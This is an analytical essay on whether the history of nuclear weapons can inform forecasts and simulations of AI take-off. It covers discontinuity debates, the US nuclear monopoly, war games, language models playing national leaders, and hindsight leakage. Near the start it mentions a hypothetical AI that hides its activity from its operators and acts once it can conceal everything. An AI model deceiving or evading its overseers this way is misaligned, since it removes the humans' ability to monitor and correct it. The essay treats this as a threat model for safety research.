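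Some of his examples come from AI. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He also imagines an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything might act at once. He expects world output to stay on trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from having much effect.

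Ord's diagram of the requirements for an atomic bomb is useful for thinking about the 95% claim. Some stages in the diagram need all of their parts, and others need only one of several alternatives. A programme that lacks one irreplaceable part has no bomb, however much of the rest it has finished. In April 1942, for example, German physicists built a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did, but Germany never came close to a weapon.

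The first critical pile is a weaker example for Yudkowsky's view of AI, because he needs a case where crossing a threshold inside a machine also causes a sudden change in the world outside. He says that earlier nuclear systems didn't produce much power, but neither did this pile. It crossed a threshold but had no more effect on the war than the piles before it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, likens AI take-off as Yudkowsky sees it to the nuclear bomb. A country either has a bomb or doesn't, and no slightly worse nuclear bomb appears first as a warning. This holds for energy per kilogram, but less well for the destruction of cities, which did give some warning. By Ord's figures, conventional bombing had already killed 25,000 people in Dresden and 100,000 in Tokyo in the six months before Hiroshima.

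In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replies to the 95% claim with the example of chimpanzees, which are biologically close to humans but can't build anything like a nuclear plant. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so their usefulness could change suddenly when brains changed slightly. People who build AI do try to make it useful, so they should find many small improvements along the way. Yudkowsky answered that the reason for the jump matters less than its having been possible. In his view, a small change in a brain's design can bring a very large gain in general ability, and AI researchers might find such a change too.

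AI companies' incentives seem different from those of the people who made the bomb. A nearly finished bomb is useless in battle, but companies can sell an AI system that does only part of a job. They therefore have a reason to build and release intermediate versions, which makes a huge gain in general usefulness less likely to come without warning. Intermediate versions offer less protection against abilities that matter only when they are nearly perfect, such as Yudkowsky's example of concealment.

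*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* describes the disagreement more precisely, as whether early human-level AI will progress mainly because existing systems improve along their present curves or because new systems arrive on much steeper ones. Nuclear weapons clearly belong to the second kind. The first ones were about 2,400 times as powerful per kilogram as the best chemical explosive, and that ratio doubled every year and a half for the next seven years. Yudkowsky can therefore fairly use the bomb as proof that such a change can happen. The history of weapons can't settle whether it will happen in AI, because that depends on whether some undiscovered method differs from present ones as much as nuclear explosives differed from chemical ones.

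In a reply quoted on the same page, Grace says that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, not a sudden improvement while developers train a single system. She argues that a jump during training matters only if it makes the finished system far better than its predecessor. The argument about speed depends on a jump in performance between systems, so a threshold like the pile's is relevant only as a possible cause of one.

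### Did a four-year lead give the United States a decisive advantage?

Christiano suggests in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, and that any other technology would have required a longer lead. His best guess is that two years would not have been enough, though he asks people who know the history better to correct him. Several people who replied think the United States had such an advantage and chose not to use it. If they are right, a company or country with a modest lead in AI might also be able to dominate its rivals.

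They point to John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb and became a consultant to the military think tank RAND in 1948. According to an account that one of them quotes, von Neumann believed that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design and that the Soviet Union would soon have its own. He thought war would be inevitable once it did, so he recommended a nuclear strike on Moscow to leave the United States dominant and prevent a far more destructive war later. He is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

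Von Neumann's reasoning depends on the probability of a later war. If that war was certain, an early one only had to be less destructive to be preferable. If it was unlikely, the United States would have killed millions of people to prevent something that probably wouldn't have happened. One commenter on Christiano's post says von Neumann was right if the chance of total nuclear war was 90% and the world got lucky, and badly wrong if mutual deterrence made peace likely. The Cold War ended without such a war, which counts against the view that one was inevitable but is consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

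Von Neumann was right about the spies, but he assumed that a first strike would have succeeded, which believers in the decisive advantage have to show. His remark about bombing today is usually dated to 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, so it isn't clear evidence of what he thought the monopoly made possible.

Other commenters doubt that the United States could have won such a war. They point out that it had few bombs and slow bombers, and that much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret, scattered sites that the United States could not have found and destroyed. An attack on Moscow would probably have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe, and the bombs could not have stopped it. Using every bomb in a first strike would also have left the United States with none.

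A defender of the decisive advantage replies that the numbers were low because the United States chose not to use its advantage. On this view, a government that intended to dominate the world would have kept production at its wartime pace, maintained its weapons properly and fought for control of the air first. Part of this argument can be checked using Ord's production figures for just after the war, which total 16 to 18 bombs a year. The table compares the official stockpile with one that grew at this rate from two bombs in 1945, ignoring any used in tests.

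| Year | Official stockpile | Stockpile at the 1945 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | 9 | 18–20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 34–38 |
| 1948 | 50 | 50–56 |
| 1949 | 170 | 66–74 |

Production at the wartime rate would have more than doubled the arsenal in 1947 but made little difference by 1948. The arsenal would still have taken until after 1950 to reach 123 bombs, which the Army Air Forces considered the minimum. A more determined government could have built more plants, but the original programme took almost three years from its first large budget to its first bomb. The objection that the United States had too few bombs therefore holds for most of its nuclear monopoly.

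The defender also argues that the United States only needed to make the Soviet Union surrender, not destroy it, and that the dozen or so bombs of 1948 would have been enough if well maintained. The official count for that year is 50, but another commenter cites a claim that there were barely a dozen, most of them unusable. If every bomber had reached a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, twelve bombs would have killed about 1.3 million people, based on the average death toll of those two cities. By Ord's figures, conventional bombing killed about 500,000 Soviet civilians in the Second World War. The Soviet government did not surrender in that war, even though total Soviet deaths were probably above 25 million.

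Japan surrendered after two bombs, and Ord thinks their most remarkable effect was on morale. But the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Ord considers it unclear whether the invasion alone would have made Japan surrender, or whether the invasion would have happened without the Hiroshima bomb. Japan's surrender, the only one to follow a nuclear attack, is therefore a poor guide to how many bombs another country would have withstood.

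Even a surrender might not have preserved the monopoly, because the United States would have had to spend decades stopping every other country from building a bomb. One commenter doubts that its intelligence services could have known where to look. He points out that in 1968 the CIA was still saying that Israel might start a weapons programme in the next several years, although Israel had built a bomb in 1966. The defender answers that inspectors in a world under American control would have had access to any site they wanted.

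American leaders also didn't know how long their lead would last. The CIA thought in 1948 that the Soviet Union would most probably test a bomb in 1953. A government that expected to keep its monopoly for five more years had little reason to start a war immediately, so we can infer little from its restraint about whether it could have won. One commenter concludes that the United States had an advantage, but not a "decisive knowable" one, and thinks it would have needed a lead of about ten years.

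Another objection is that four years is a long lead in any technology that matters in war. A country with fighter aircraft, tanks or codebreaking four years ahead of everyone else's could also have changed the outcome of the Second World War. If so, the bomb was less special than Christiano suggests. But the same argument makes a small lead in AI more worrying. If AI research became ten times as fast, a five-month lead would be worth more than four years of progress at the old rate, even if AI improved smoothly.

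The slow growth of the American stockpile may not have a close parallel in AI either. A commenter points out that the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until after 1950, whereas anyone who has written a program can copy it almost for free. He concludes that nuclear weapons are a bad analogy for the risks of AI. His point makes the American nuclear monopoly a less reassuring precedent, because a leading AI developer wouldn't have to wait years for a useful number of copies. A second commenter in the same discussion says that AI must still move physical objects to do serious harm, and a third replies that it could do plenty through computers alone.

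Copying an AI system is easy, but running each copy takes computing power, and new chip factories and data centres take years to build. The developer's initial advantage would therefore depend on how many computers it already had.

The ease of copying a trained AI model would also help a thief. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry to use them. Someone who stole a trained model would need only enough computers to run it. Hatz notes that researchers who favour controls on chips see no direct nuclear parallel to this risk. A lead in AI could bring power faster than the American nuclear lead of 1945 did, but it could also disappear faster.

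All these arguments concern a shift in power between states, which can happen without a jump in performance. The nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a four-year lead is decisive, because the United States never tried to exploit it and probably lacked the means to do so for most of that time.

### Would superintelligence follow human-level AI as the hydrogen bomb followed the atomic bomb?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people overrate the atomic bomb and underrate the hydrogen bomb. The Hiroshima bomb did about as much damage as a large conventional raid. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb released more energy in one explosion than all the bombs of the Second World War. He expects a similar jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at every intellectual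 task. Once AI could do the work of AI researchers, he writes, vast numbers of copies might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

His account of the weapons is broadly accurate. Mike, the first American hydrogen bomb test, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb and roughly three times the usual estimate for all the bombs used in the Second World War. The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its yield, but Mike could still have flattened about 80 times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb, enough to threaten a whole urban region rather than a single city.

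One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* calls the hydrogen bomb another discontinuous jump, of between 10 and 1,000 times. It was discontinuous measured against chemical explosives, but it came less than four years ahead of the post-1945 trend in energy per kilogram. This resembles what *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls "continuous, but fast" growth. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only very rapid progress after human-level AI arrives, not a second discontinuity, and the decade after 1945 is a good example of rapid progress following a breakthrough.

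However, scientists designed hydrogen bombs, using money and computers from governments, whereas Aschenbrenner expects human-level AI to do the research that produces superintelligence. The nuclear case therefore contains no example of the feedback he relies on. To defend his forecast of a year or less, he needs evidence about AI research, such as how much harder each improvement is than the last.

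The seven years between the two weapons aren't a natural waiting time either. Ord recounts that a group under Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was already studying the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1942, three years before the first atomic explosion. The second weapon took ten years from that summer, but less than three from January 1950, when President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. Other countries took three to eight years to get from their first atomic bomb to their first hydrogen bomb. The interval depended heavily on when governments decided to fund the work and on what scientists elsewhere had already shown to be possible.

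Physicists had good evidence that much more energy could be released, because they knew that fusion powers the Sun. AI researchers have no comparable example of a superintelligence. Computers far surpass people in games such as Go, which shows that human ability isn't a limit in narrow fields, but not how large the gain would be in science or politics. The hydrogen bomb is a useful warning against assuming that the first version of a powerful technology is close to the last, but it doesn't indicate how much later AI would improve on the first version.

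### Would anyone recognise the threshold?

Early estimates of the bomb show how badly experts can misjudge a technology that they understand in principle. According to Ord, the first published estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb, in May 1939, was 44 tons. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls thought that a pound or two would be enough. Both estimates were far off. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, less than a fortieth of what the American uranium plants cost. Its estimate of the explosive yield was much more accurate, at about a quarter of the true figure. A model based on the experts' 1941 cost estimate would therefore have made the bomb look far too easy to build.

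When Szilard wanted to keep the chain reaction secret in 1939, Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance that one would work, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would and prepare for it. Ord says the same confusion over what counted as conservative arose in discussions of AI safety, including at a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. AI researchers assumed that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety researchers made the opposite assumption.

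Ord's main lesson for AI is that developers could not keep important ideas secret from rivals for long. Even with security as good as that of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years of a breakthrough. The leading developer would then have almost no lead to use for safety work. For this reason, he thinks it would not work to build more powerful AI first and leave safety until just before it reaches human level, as some people have suggested.

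The dates he gives for Soviet spying match that range. The MAUD report was complete in July 1941, and a spy in London sent Moscow a summary in September. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and the Soviet Union learned of its use for a bomb in March 1943.

But a rival who has the ideas may still be years behind. The Soviet Union tested its bomb more than six years after learning about plutonium, because it still needed uranium, production plants and, until the war ended, money. The Americans took about four and a half years to get from isolating plutonium to testing a bomb. Ord's conclusion is stronger for AI if ideas are the main obstacle, or if spies can steal a finished model, and weaker if rivals lack chips. His advice to do safety research alongside other AI research is sensible in either case, because nobody could count on a long lead.

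Some important nuclear ideas were published openly, but rival countries didn't always notice them or recognise their importance. The Americans published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in 1940, but Soviet scientists overlooked the article for three years and recognised its importance only after spies had told them about plutonium. Germany appears to have missed Soviet measurements in a prominent journal that would have corrected an error in its own reactor work.

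In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell that human-level AI was within reach of a huge, well-funded project. They observe that money can't always buy progress. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts that large teams could work on at the same time. They call this stage the "runway", and say that a problem's "surface area" grows when more people can usefully work on it at once.

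They list signs that AI research is approaching this stage:

- Researchers can name the problems that remain, and solving them all would produce human-level AI.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more data, computing power or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on unpredictable discoveries.
- They have several approaches to try at once, and can test each one quickly.
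- Companies and governments suddenly change how they spend money or what they keep secret.

They argue that the danger is that states may change their behaviour very quickly. While a government believes that no amount of money would produce human-level AI soon, it gains little by breaking an agreement to cooperate. Once it believes that a large project would succeed, it has a strong reason to start one and must assume that its rivals are thinking the same, so it may start before it is sure. The argument depends on a threshold in knowledge that changes what governments expect, and it holds even without a jump in AI performance.

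The American decision to build the bomb fits this account fairly well. The government committed itself in September 1942 without waiting for proof from Fermi's pile, which first worked three months later. But the change was less automatic than Levin and Maas suggest. The MAUD report reached the head of the American uranium committee in 1941, and he filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had answered.

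Germany similarly missed its own chance. Heisenberg realised after the war that the reactor result of April 1942 had been the time to argue for a much larger programme. The physicists did not do so, and the government gave the work a lower priority. The American and German teams had comparable evidence within months of each other, but only the American government acted on it. A forecaster who looked only at the state of the science would have expected both governments to act.

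Part of Levin and Maas's test now looks dated. They estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, 0.4% of American GDP, and thought private companies effectively could not afford it. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and they took this as evidence that human-level AI was not yet within reach. Technology companies now spend several times $80 billion a year on computing infrastructure, much of it for AI. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this suggests the companies think money can buy much more progress than it could in 2020. But the companies may also expect profits from systems well short of human level, so the spending is ambiguous evidence. Levin and Maas give an example of a mistaken bet, an AI programme on which the American military spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993, when the field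 was far too immature.

They hoped that outsiders would notice a secret project from rumours and sudden changes in behaviour, and this has worked before. Ord reports that in 1940 Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. But British and American scientists feared a German bomb long after Germany had stopped seriously trying to build one. Such clues can reveal that a project exists, but they are a much less reliable guide to how close it is to success.

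Hatz describes a recent proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", that adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence. States would refrain from racing for dominance through superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the data centres they used. The threat works only if rivals notice in time that a project is approaching the dangerous stage.

There are good reasons to doubt that they would. Many of the works Hatz reviewed stress how hard it is to monitor software that changes quickly and that many groups develop at once. A nuclear test leaves radioactive material in the air for others to detect, but crossing a threshold in AI research might leave no such trace. Even the people doing the research might need years of data to be sure that progress had begun to speed up by itself.

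Hatz also reports a more hopeful view from Baker (2023), who studied how countries verified nuclear treaties. Baker thinks monitoring AI could become about as manageable as verifying those treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips, which are physical and easier to count than programs. But inspectors who counted a rival's chips would still not know how capable its newest AI was. A state that relied on their reports might attack a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one had succeeded.

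## How have simulations been tested by replaying history?

Nobody appears to have tested a published simulation of AI take-off on nuclear history. The nearest precedents are games and computer models that replay a war, the politics of rival alliances or the growth of an industry. The older ones only partly matched the real world, and some of the matches depended on how the researchers measured them. Several recent ones replace human players with language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including accounts of how the real events turned out.

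### The crisis of 1914

In the summer of 1961, students at Northwestern University played the leaders of five European powers in the crisis that led to the First World War. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two runs of this exercise. It used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which people make decisions for imaginary countries and fixed rules determine the economic and political consequences. The players received a history of their world, policy statements and real diplomatic messages from 1914, disguised to hide which crisis it was.

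The researchers also tried to match the students' personalities to those of the leaders they played. They call the leaders' profiles tentative because they took the traits from a small sample of documents and no second person checked the coding.

They compared the game with history by checking the students' decisions against the events of July 1914 and coding the messages for hostility and for statements about military capability. The coders agreed fairly well, with reliability scores of 0.82 and 0.83 out of 1. But one of the relationships they examined in the 1914 documents was statistically significant only for the five powers in the game, and not when another researcher, Dina Zinnes, included Serbia. This is a problem because the war began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia.

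Two runs are also very few, since they would end the same way half the time even if war in the game were as random as a coin toss. Hermann and Hermann present the work as a trial of a method for evaluating simulations, not a validation of the game. They had doubts about publishing it, and did so partly because other authors were already discussing the results.

The disguise worked only partly. Afterwards, the players marked how closely each situation on a list of historical ones resembled the game. Many noted a likeness to the First World War, but most also marked other events, such as Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. They may have noticed the resemblance only because they saw the list, and they weren't asked when they had noticed it. Near the end of one run, a messenger had apparently suggested it to several of them.

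When asked the same question, six of the nine messengers who carried communications between the teams reported a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann suggest that the messengers noticed more because they had an overall view of events. If so, disguising a historical crisis works least well on participants who see the most of it, which is a problem for simulations that give one language model a full account.

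### A world with many nuclear powers

*Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used the same game to study a future in which many countries had nuclear weapons. High-school students played seventeen runs, each with seven countries in two rival blocs. At first only the leading country of each bloc had nuclear weapons, and partway through the others acquired them. The blocs then became less cohesive, and their members felt less threatened by the other side and more threatened by their own allies.

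Some of Brody's result resembles what happened. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, by which time its alliance with the Soviet Union had collapsed. But the Chinese–Soviet quarrel began before the Chinese bomb, and Soviet reluctance to help China build one was among its causes. Britain had nuclear weapons from 1952 and remained a close American ally. Most members of the two alliances never got their own nuclear weapons, so the conditions of Brody's experiment never occurred, and history can't really confirm or refute his result.

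Zinnes (1966) did test Brody's data against history, though on a different question. *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* tested hypotheses about hostility between allies and rivals on both the game and the documents of 1914. One hypothesis was that countries see more threat from the other bloc than from their own. Zinnes counted the game as matching history if a relationship was statistically significant in both sets of data, even if it was much stronger in one.

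Brody had measured hostility in the game with an index from psychology, while Zinnes measured it in the 1914 documents by the frequency of hostile statements. To check whether the two measures were interchangeable, she calculated both for the game and found small negative correlations between them. The 1914 documents supported almost all the hypotheses that the game supported under the index, but when she used frequency counts for the game too, it failed to support most of them. So the apparent agreement on expressed hostility came from comparing two different quantities, and Zinnes could not explain why it disappeared.

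She records another objection from the psychologist Dean Pruitt. If countries both feel more threatened by the rival bloc and express more hostility towards it, threat and hostility will be correlated across pairs of countries. A hypothesis about that correlation therefore partly repeats the separate hypotheses about threat and hostility, so confirming all three is less impressive than it looks. Anyone testing a take-off model on the nuclear record would have the same problem, because many facts in the record follow from others. A model that gives the right date for the first bomb and the right rate of production will also give the right size for the early stockpile, so matching the stockpile is not additional evidence for the model.

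Zinnes calls her results only suggestive because 1914 was a single crisis, and perhaps an unusual one since it ended in war. But the crisis was very well documented. After the war, new governments in Germany, Austria and Russia published the papers of the regimes they had replaced, partly to discredit those regimes, and Britain and France felt compelled to publish most of theirs.

The Inter-Nation Simulation had mediocre results in a broader comparison. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, examined how three attributes of countries related to fourteen kinds of behaviour, both in the game and in the real world. The game's relationships agreed with the real ones in just under half of the cases. Guessing would have done about as well if only the sign, positive or negative, had to match. Bremer also replaced the human players with programmed rules and ran 24 simulated international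 systems. This version matched the real world in about two-thirds of the relationships.

That improvement suggests that human players do not automatically make a simulation more realistic. Students may behave less like real leaders than a good set of rules does. They may also behave differently from one run to the next, which would limit how well the game could match anything. *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (Nardin and Cutler, 1969) examined this consistency with 21 comparisons between two series of runs.

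Bremer had more trouble matching the speed of change. When he treated one period of the simulation as a year, the simulated countries changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years, and looked more like countries preparing for a major war. When he treated it as a decade, the match improved. He concluded that the model was better for long trends than for short-term changes. Adjusting the timescale this way is reasonable for a general theory of international relations, but it would make a test of take-off nearly worthless, because a modeller could turn a slow take-off into a fast one just by deciding afterwards that a period lasts one year rather than ten.

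### Replaying an industry and changing the rules

Economists have built models that aim to reproduce a particular history. *'History-Friendly' Models of Industry Evolution* (Malerba, Nelson, Orsenigo and Winter, 1999) simulates the American computer industry. The simulated firms spend money on research to make computers cheaper or more powerful. Large organisations care more about power and small users more about price, and both tend to buy from established brands. The firms start with transistors. Microprocessors become available at a date chosen by the modellers and make personal computers possible.

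With suitable parameters, one simulated firm comes to dominate the market for large computers, as IBM did. It survives the arrival of microprocessors and enters the market for personal computers, but does not dominate it. The economists then changed the assumptions to see which ones the result depended on. When they made customers less loyal to established brands, for example, the market for large computers became much less concentrated.

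Changing the assumptions this way shows what causes IBM's dominance in the model, but not that the same thing caused it in reality, because nobody can observe an American computer industry without brand loyalty. The first step, reproducing the history, calibrates the model but doesn't validate it, because the economists knew the history when they chose the parameters, and a different mechanism might have reproduced it equally well.

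The model's treatment of the microprocessor is its most instructive part for studying sudden change. It takes the microprocessor's arrival as given and calculates how firms respond. A similar model of the atomic bomb would have to take the discovery of fission as given, but it could help estimate how much later the bomb would have come without the war.

Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973), in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*, point out that a theory with several random processes may forecast a system well without explaining why events happen when they do. They also argue that how accurate a theory must be depends on its purpose. A modest fit can be enough for a theory of how often rival alliances interact, but a theory of how many missile launchers a country could build in secret has to be far more accurate if a government will rely on it to sign an arms treaty. They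 suggest judging a forecast against the best available alternative, which may be a much tougher standard than chance. For the Soviet bomb, a simulation would have to beat the physicists who estimated "about five years" in 1946, which was two years too long.

### Language models as national leaders

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to play the countries in the world wars. This is much cheaper than bringing students together, and a researcher can run the same crisis hundreds of times. That would remove the main weakness of the 1914 exercise if each run were a separate test, but it isn't, because the model was trained on many accounts of both wars. Hiding the countries' names doesn't fix this, since their alliances, armies and quarrels still identify them.

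In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead invented nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the Cold War, rather than replay a real crisis. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

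1. In each turn, both models assess the situation and their opponent.
2. They predict the opponent's next move and say how confident they are.
3. They choose a public signal and a private action, which may differ, so they can bluff.
4. Occasionally the program replaces the action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident knows it wasn't deliberate.

The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and a few games reached strategic nuclear attack. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

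Payne compares these results with theories of strategy. He finds support for Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Robert Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other, but no sign that a taboo against nuclear weapons restrained the models. Agreement with a famous theory is weak evidence here, because the models' training data probably includes a great deal about Schelling and Jervis, and the models may be reproducing those ideas whether or not real leaders behave that way. Disagreement is more informative, because the training data surely covered the nuclear taboo as well, and the models still used nuclear weapons.

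The simulation would probably match real crises poorly. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. Players that never give way could not reproduce that ending. Payne did not set out to reproduce it, and he argues that simulations of this kind are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. For that, researchers could use the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban crisis, which Payne says run to 43 hours and about 260,000 words.

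A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people more directly, by giving models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, who cites the study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

His own results also depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, Claude won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With one, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. This matters for hindcasts because the leaders in a real crisis usually don't know when it will end, but a researcher replaying it does. If the researcher sets the real end date as a deadline, that knowledge alone could decide the result.

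### Games of the AI race

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game about AI take-off. Its players lead the United States, China and technology companies as they try to build radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about patterns they had noticed.

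In the simulations, teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there were usually several winners. Theft of AI models or algorithms was one of the most common events. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally. Countries losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

The facilitators want to explore plausible futures and make players aware of the risks. They don't claim to have validated the game against history, which would be hard to do with their data. The rules include assumptions about how quickly AI improves, so frequent ties may reflect those assumptions rather than the players' decisions. Also, the evidence comes from the memories of three people who ran the games and knew, by the time of the interviews, how AI had developed since 2020. Hermann, Phillips and Thorson would not try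 to validate plausible scenarios through their forecasts, because a scenario without an explicit theory gives no basis for trusting the next one.

The nuclear record would be a useful check on the ties. A version of the game set in 1942, with the same rules for research, spying and alliances, should produce an American lead of several years in a good share of runs. If the Soviet Union usually caught up by 1945, the rules would make catching up too easy. They might still be right for AI, which is easier to copy than a uranium plant, but the designers would have to justify the difference.

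The games have also produced some evidence free of hindsight, because players in 2020 could not have known what AI would be able to do in 2024. If the organisers kept detailed records of the early games, they could compare the players' decisions and the game's timetable with what companies and governments later did.

### How knowledge of the outcome gets in

Hindsight leakage occurs when knowledge of what really happened affects a hindcast. This can happen before play begins, as it did in the 1914 exercise. Hermann and Hermann chose Philippe Berthelot, a French official, as one of the leaders because he had great influence in July 1914. He was influential then because the president, the prime minister and the head of the foreign ministry's political section were all away in Russia and the acting minister knew little about foreign affairs. Nobody designing the game in June 1914 would have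 thought to include him.

A modeller of the Manhattan Project could easily do the same by giving players plutonium and enriched uranium as the two possible routes to a bomb, which removes years of uncertainty about which routes would work. Neither disguising the scenario nor having honest players prevents this kind of leakage, because the information is in the rules.

Leakage through players and language models is easier to describe with numbers. Suppose that a player recognises a share *q* of the cases and then simply repeats history. In the other cases the player forecasts correctly with probability *p*. The share of correct forecasts is

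*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

If the player gets 80% right, the player's real forecasting ability, *p*, depends heavily on how many cases the player recognised.

| Share of cases recognised | Real forecasting ability |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 67% | 40% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

Sixty-seven percent of the messengers saw a likeness to the First World War. When recognition is near that level, a small error in estimating it changes the result from fairly good to useless. The problem is worse with a single case such as Hiroshima, because a player who recognises it provides no evidence of ability.

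This calculation assumes that players who recognise the case follow the historical path, but they may depart from it. A student who realises that the crisis is July 1914 has a good reason to call a peace conference. A language model that recognises the summer of 1945 might refuse to drop the bomb because its developers trained it to avoid harm. So leakage can make a simulation look either better or worse than it is.

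### Disguise, altered facts and old text

Disguising events is the easiest way to keep players from recognizing them, but it works poorly for unusual ones. Although a game can give Germany and Russia invented names, it can hardly disguise a secret wartime project to build a bomb from a newly discovered reaction in a heavy metal, because only one such project was the first to succeed. Removing more detail makes recognition less likely, but it also removes the physics and industrial figures that players need to make a sensible forecast.

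The benefit of a disguise is also hard to measure. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) used a language model to choose shares based on news headlines from the period covered by its training data. They expected removing the companies' names to worsen the results, because the model could no longer draw on what had happened to those companies, but the results improved. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its analysis of the headlines, and that this mattered more than its recall of later prices. Comparing results with and without a disguise therefore mixes the two effects, so a small difference does not show that there was little leakage.

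Changing the facts is a better way to detect memory. A researcher could run the simulation as if the 1939 estimate of 44 tons of uranium for a bomb had been right. The bomb would be far too heavy for any aircraft of the time, and collecting the material would take much longer. If the language model still has an American bomber destroy a Japanese city in August 1945, it is repeating history from its training data instead of reasoning from the changed estimate. The researcher could also make other changes, such as having physicists recognise fission in 1934, and check whether the dates move in a sensible direction.

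The disadvantage of altering history is that there is no real outcome to compare with the model's. We can say that a heavier bomb should come later, but not whether it should come in 1950 or 1960. A test with altered facts can therefore reveal that a model relies on memory, but passing the test doesn't validate the model.

Training a language model only on text from before a cut-off date is a direct way to stop it from recalling later events. He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of models this way and used them to predict share prices from financial news. A trading strategy based on their models earned risk-adjusted returns similar to those of a strategy based on a much larger ordinary model, so the restriction did little harm on that task. Playing the leader of a country for many turns requires much more general ability, which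 small models may not have.

Models with earlier cut-off dates are harder to train well because less text from earlier periods survives in digital form. In December 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The group trained each model on about 80 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers of leading models now commonly use more than ten trillion, over a hundred times as many. Researchers also have to exclude misdated documents and later editions of old books, since a few mentions of Hiroshima could spoil a model whose training text is supposed to end in 1939.

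Secrecy creates another difficulty, specific to weapons. A model trained on public text up to 1944 has roughly the information a newspaper reader had, and the newspapers contained nothing about the plants at Oak Ridge. To give the model the information General Groves had, a researcher has to supply secret documents that became public later. A modern researcher choosing those documents will tend to pick the ones that turned out to matter.

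The Soviet bomb of 1949 is a better candidate for a clean test than Hiroshima. The training data for a model with a 1946 cut-off would show that atomic bombs worked and would include the official American account of how the United States made them. Researchers could ask the model when the Soviet Union would test a bomb and compare its answers with forecasts made around that time by Groves, the physicists and the CIA, who couldn't know the outcome either. The researchers could then add the secret evidence piece by piece, starting with what analysts had in 1946 about Soviet uranium, and see whether the model's forecast improves or gets worse, as the American experts' forecasts did.

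## How far could nuclear data fix a take-off model's parameters?

Nuclear history could help set a few parameters in a take-off model, mainly how quickly spending can grow in an emergency and how long a rival needs to catch up. It offers almost no information about the parameters that determine whether take-off is fast or slow, such as how much AI must improve between doing some human work and doing all of it. Even where nuclear history applies, there are so few cases that very different models can fit them equally well.

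### What present models are calibrated on

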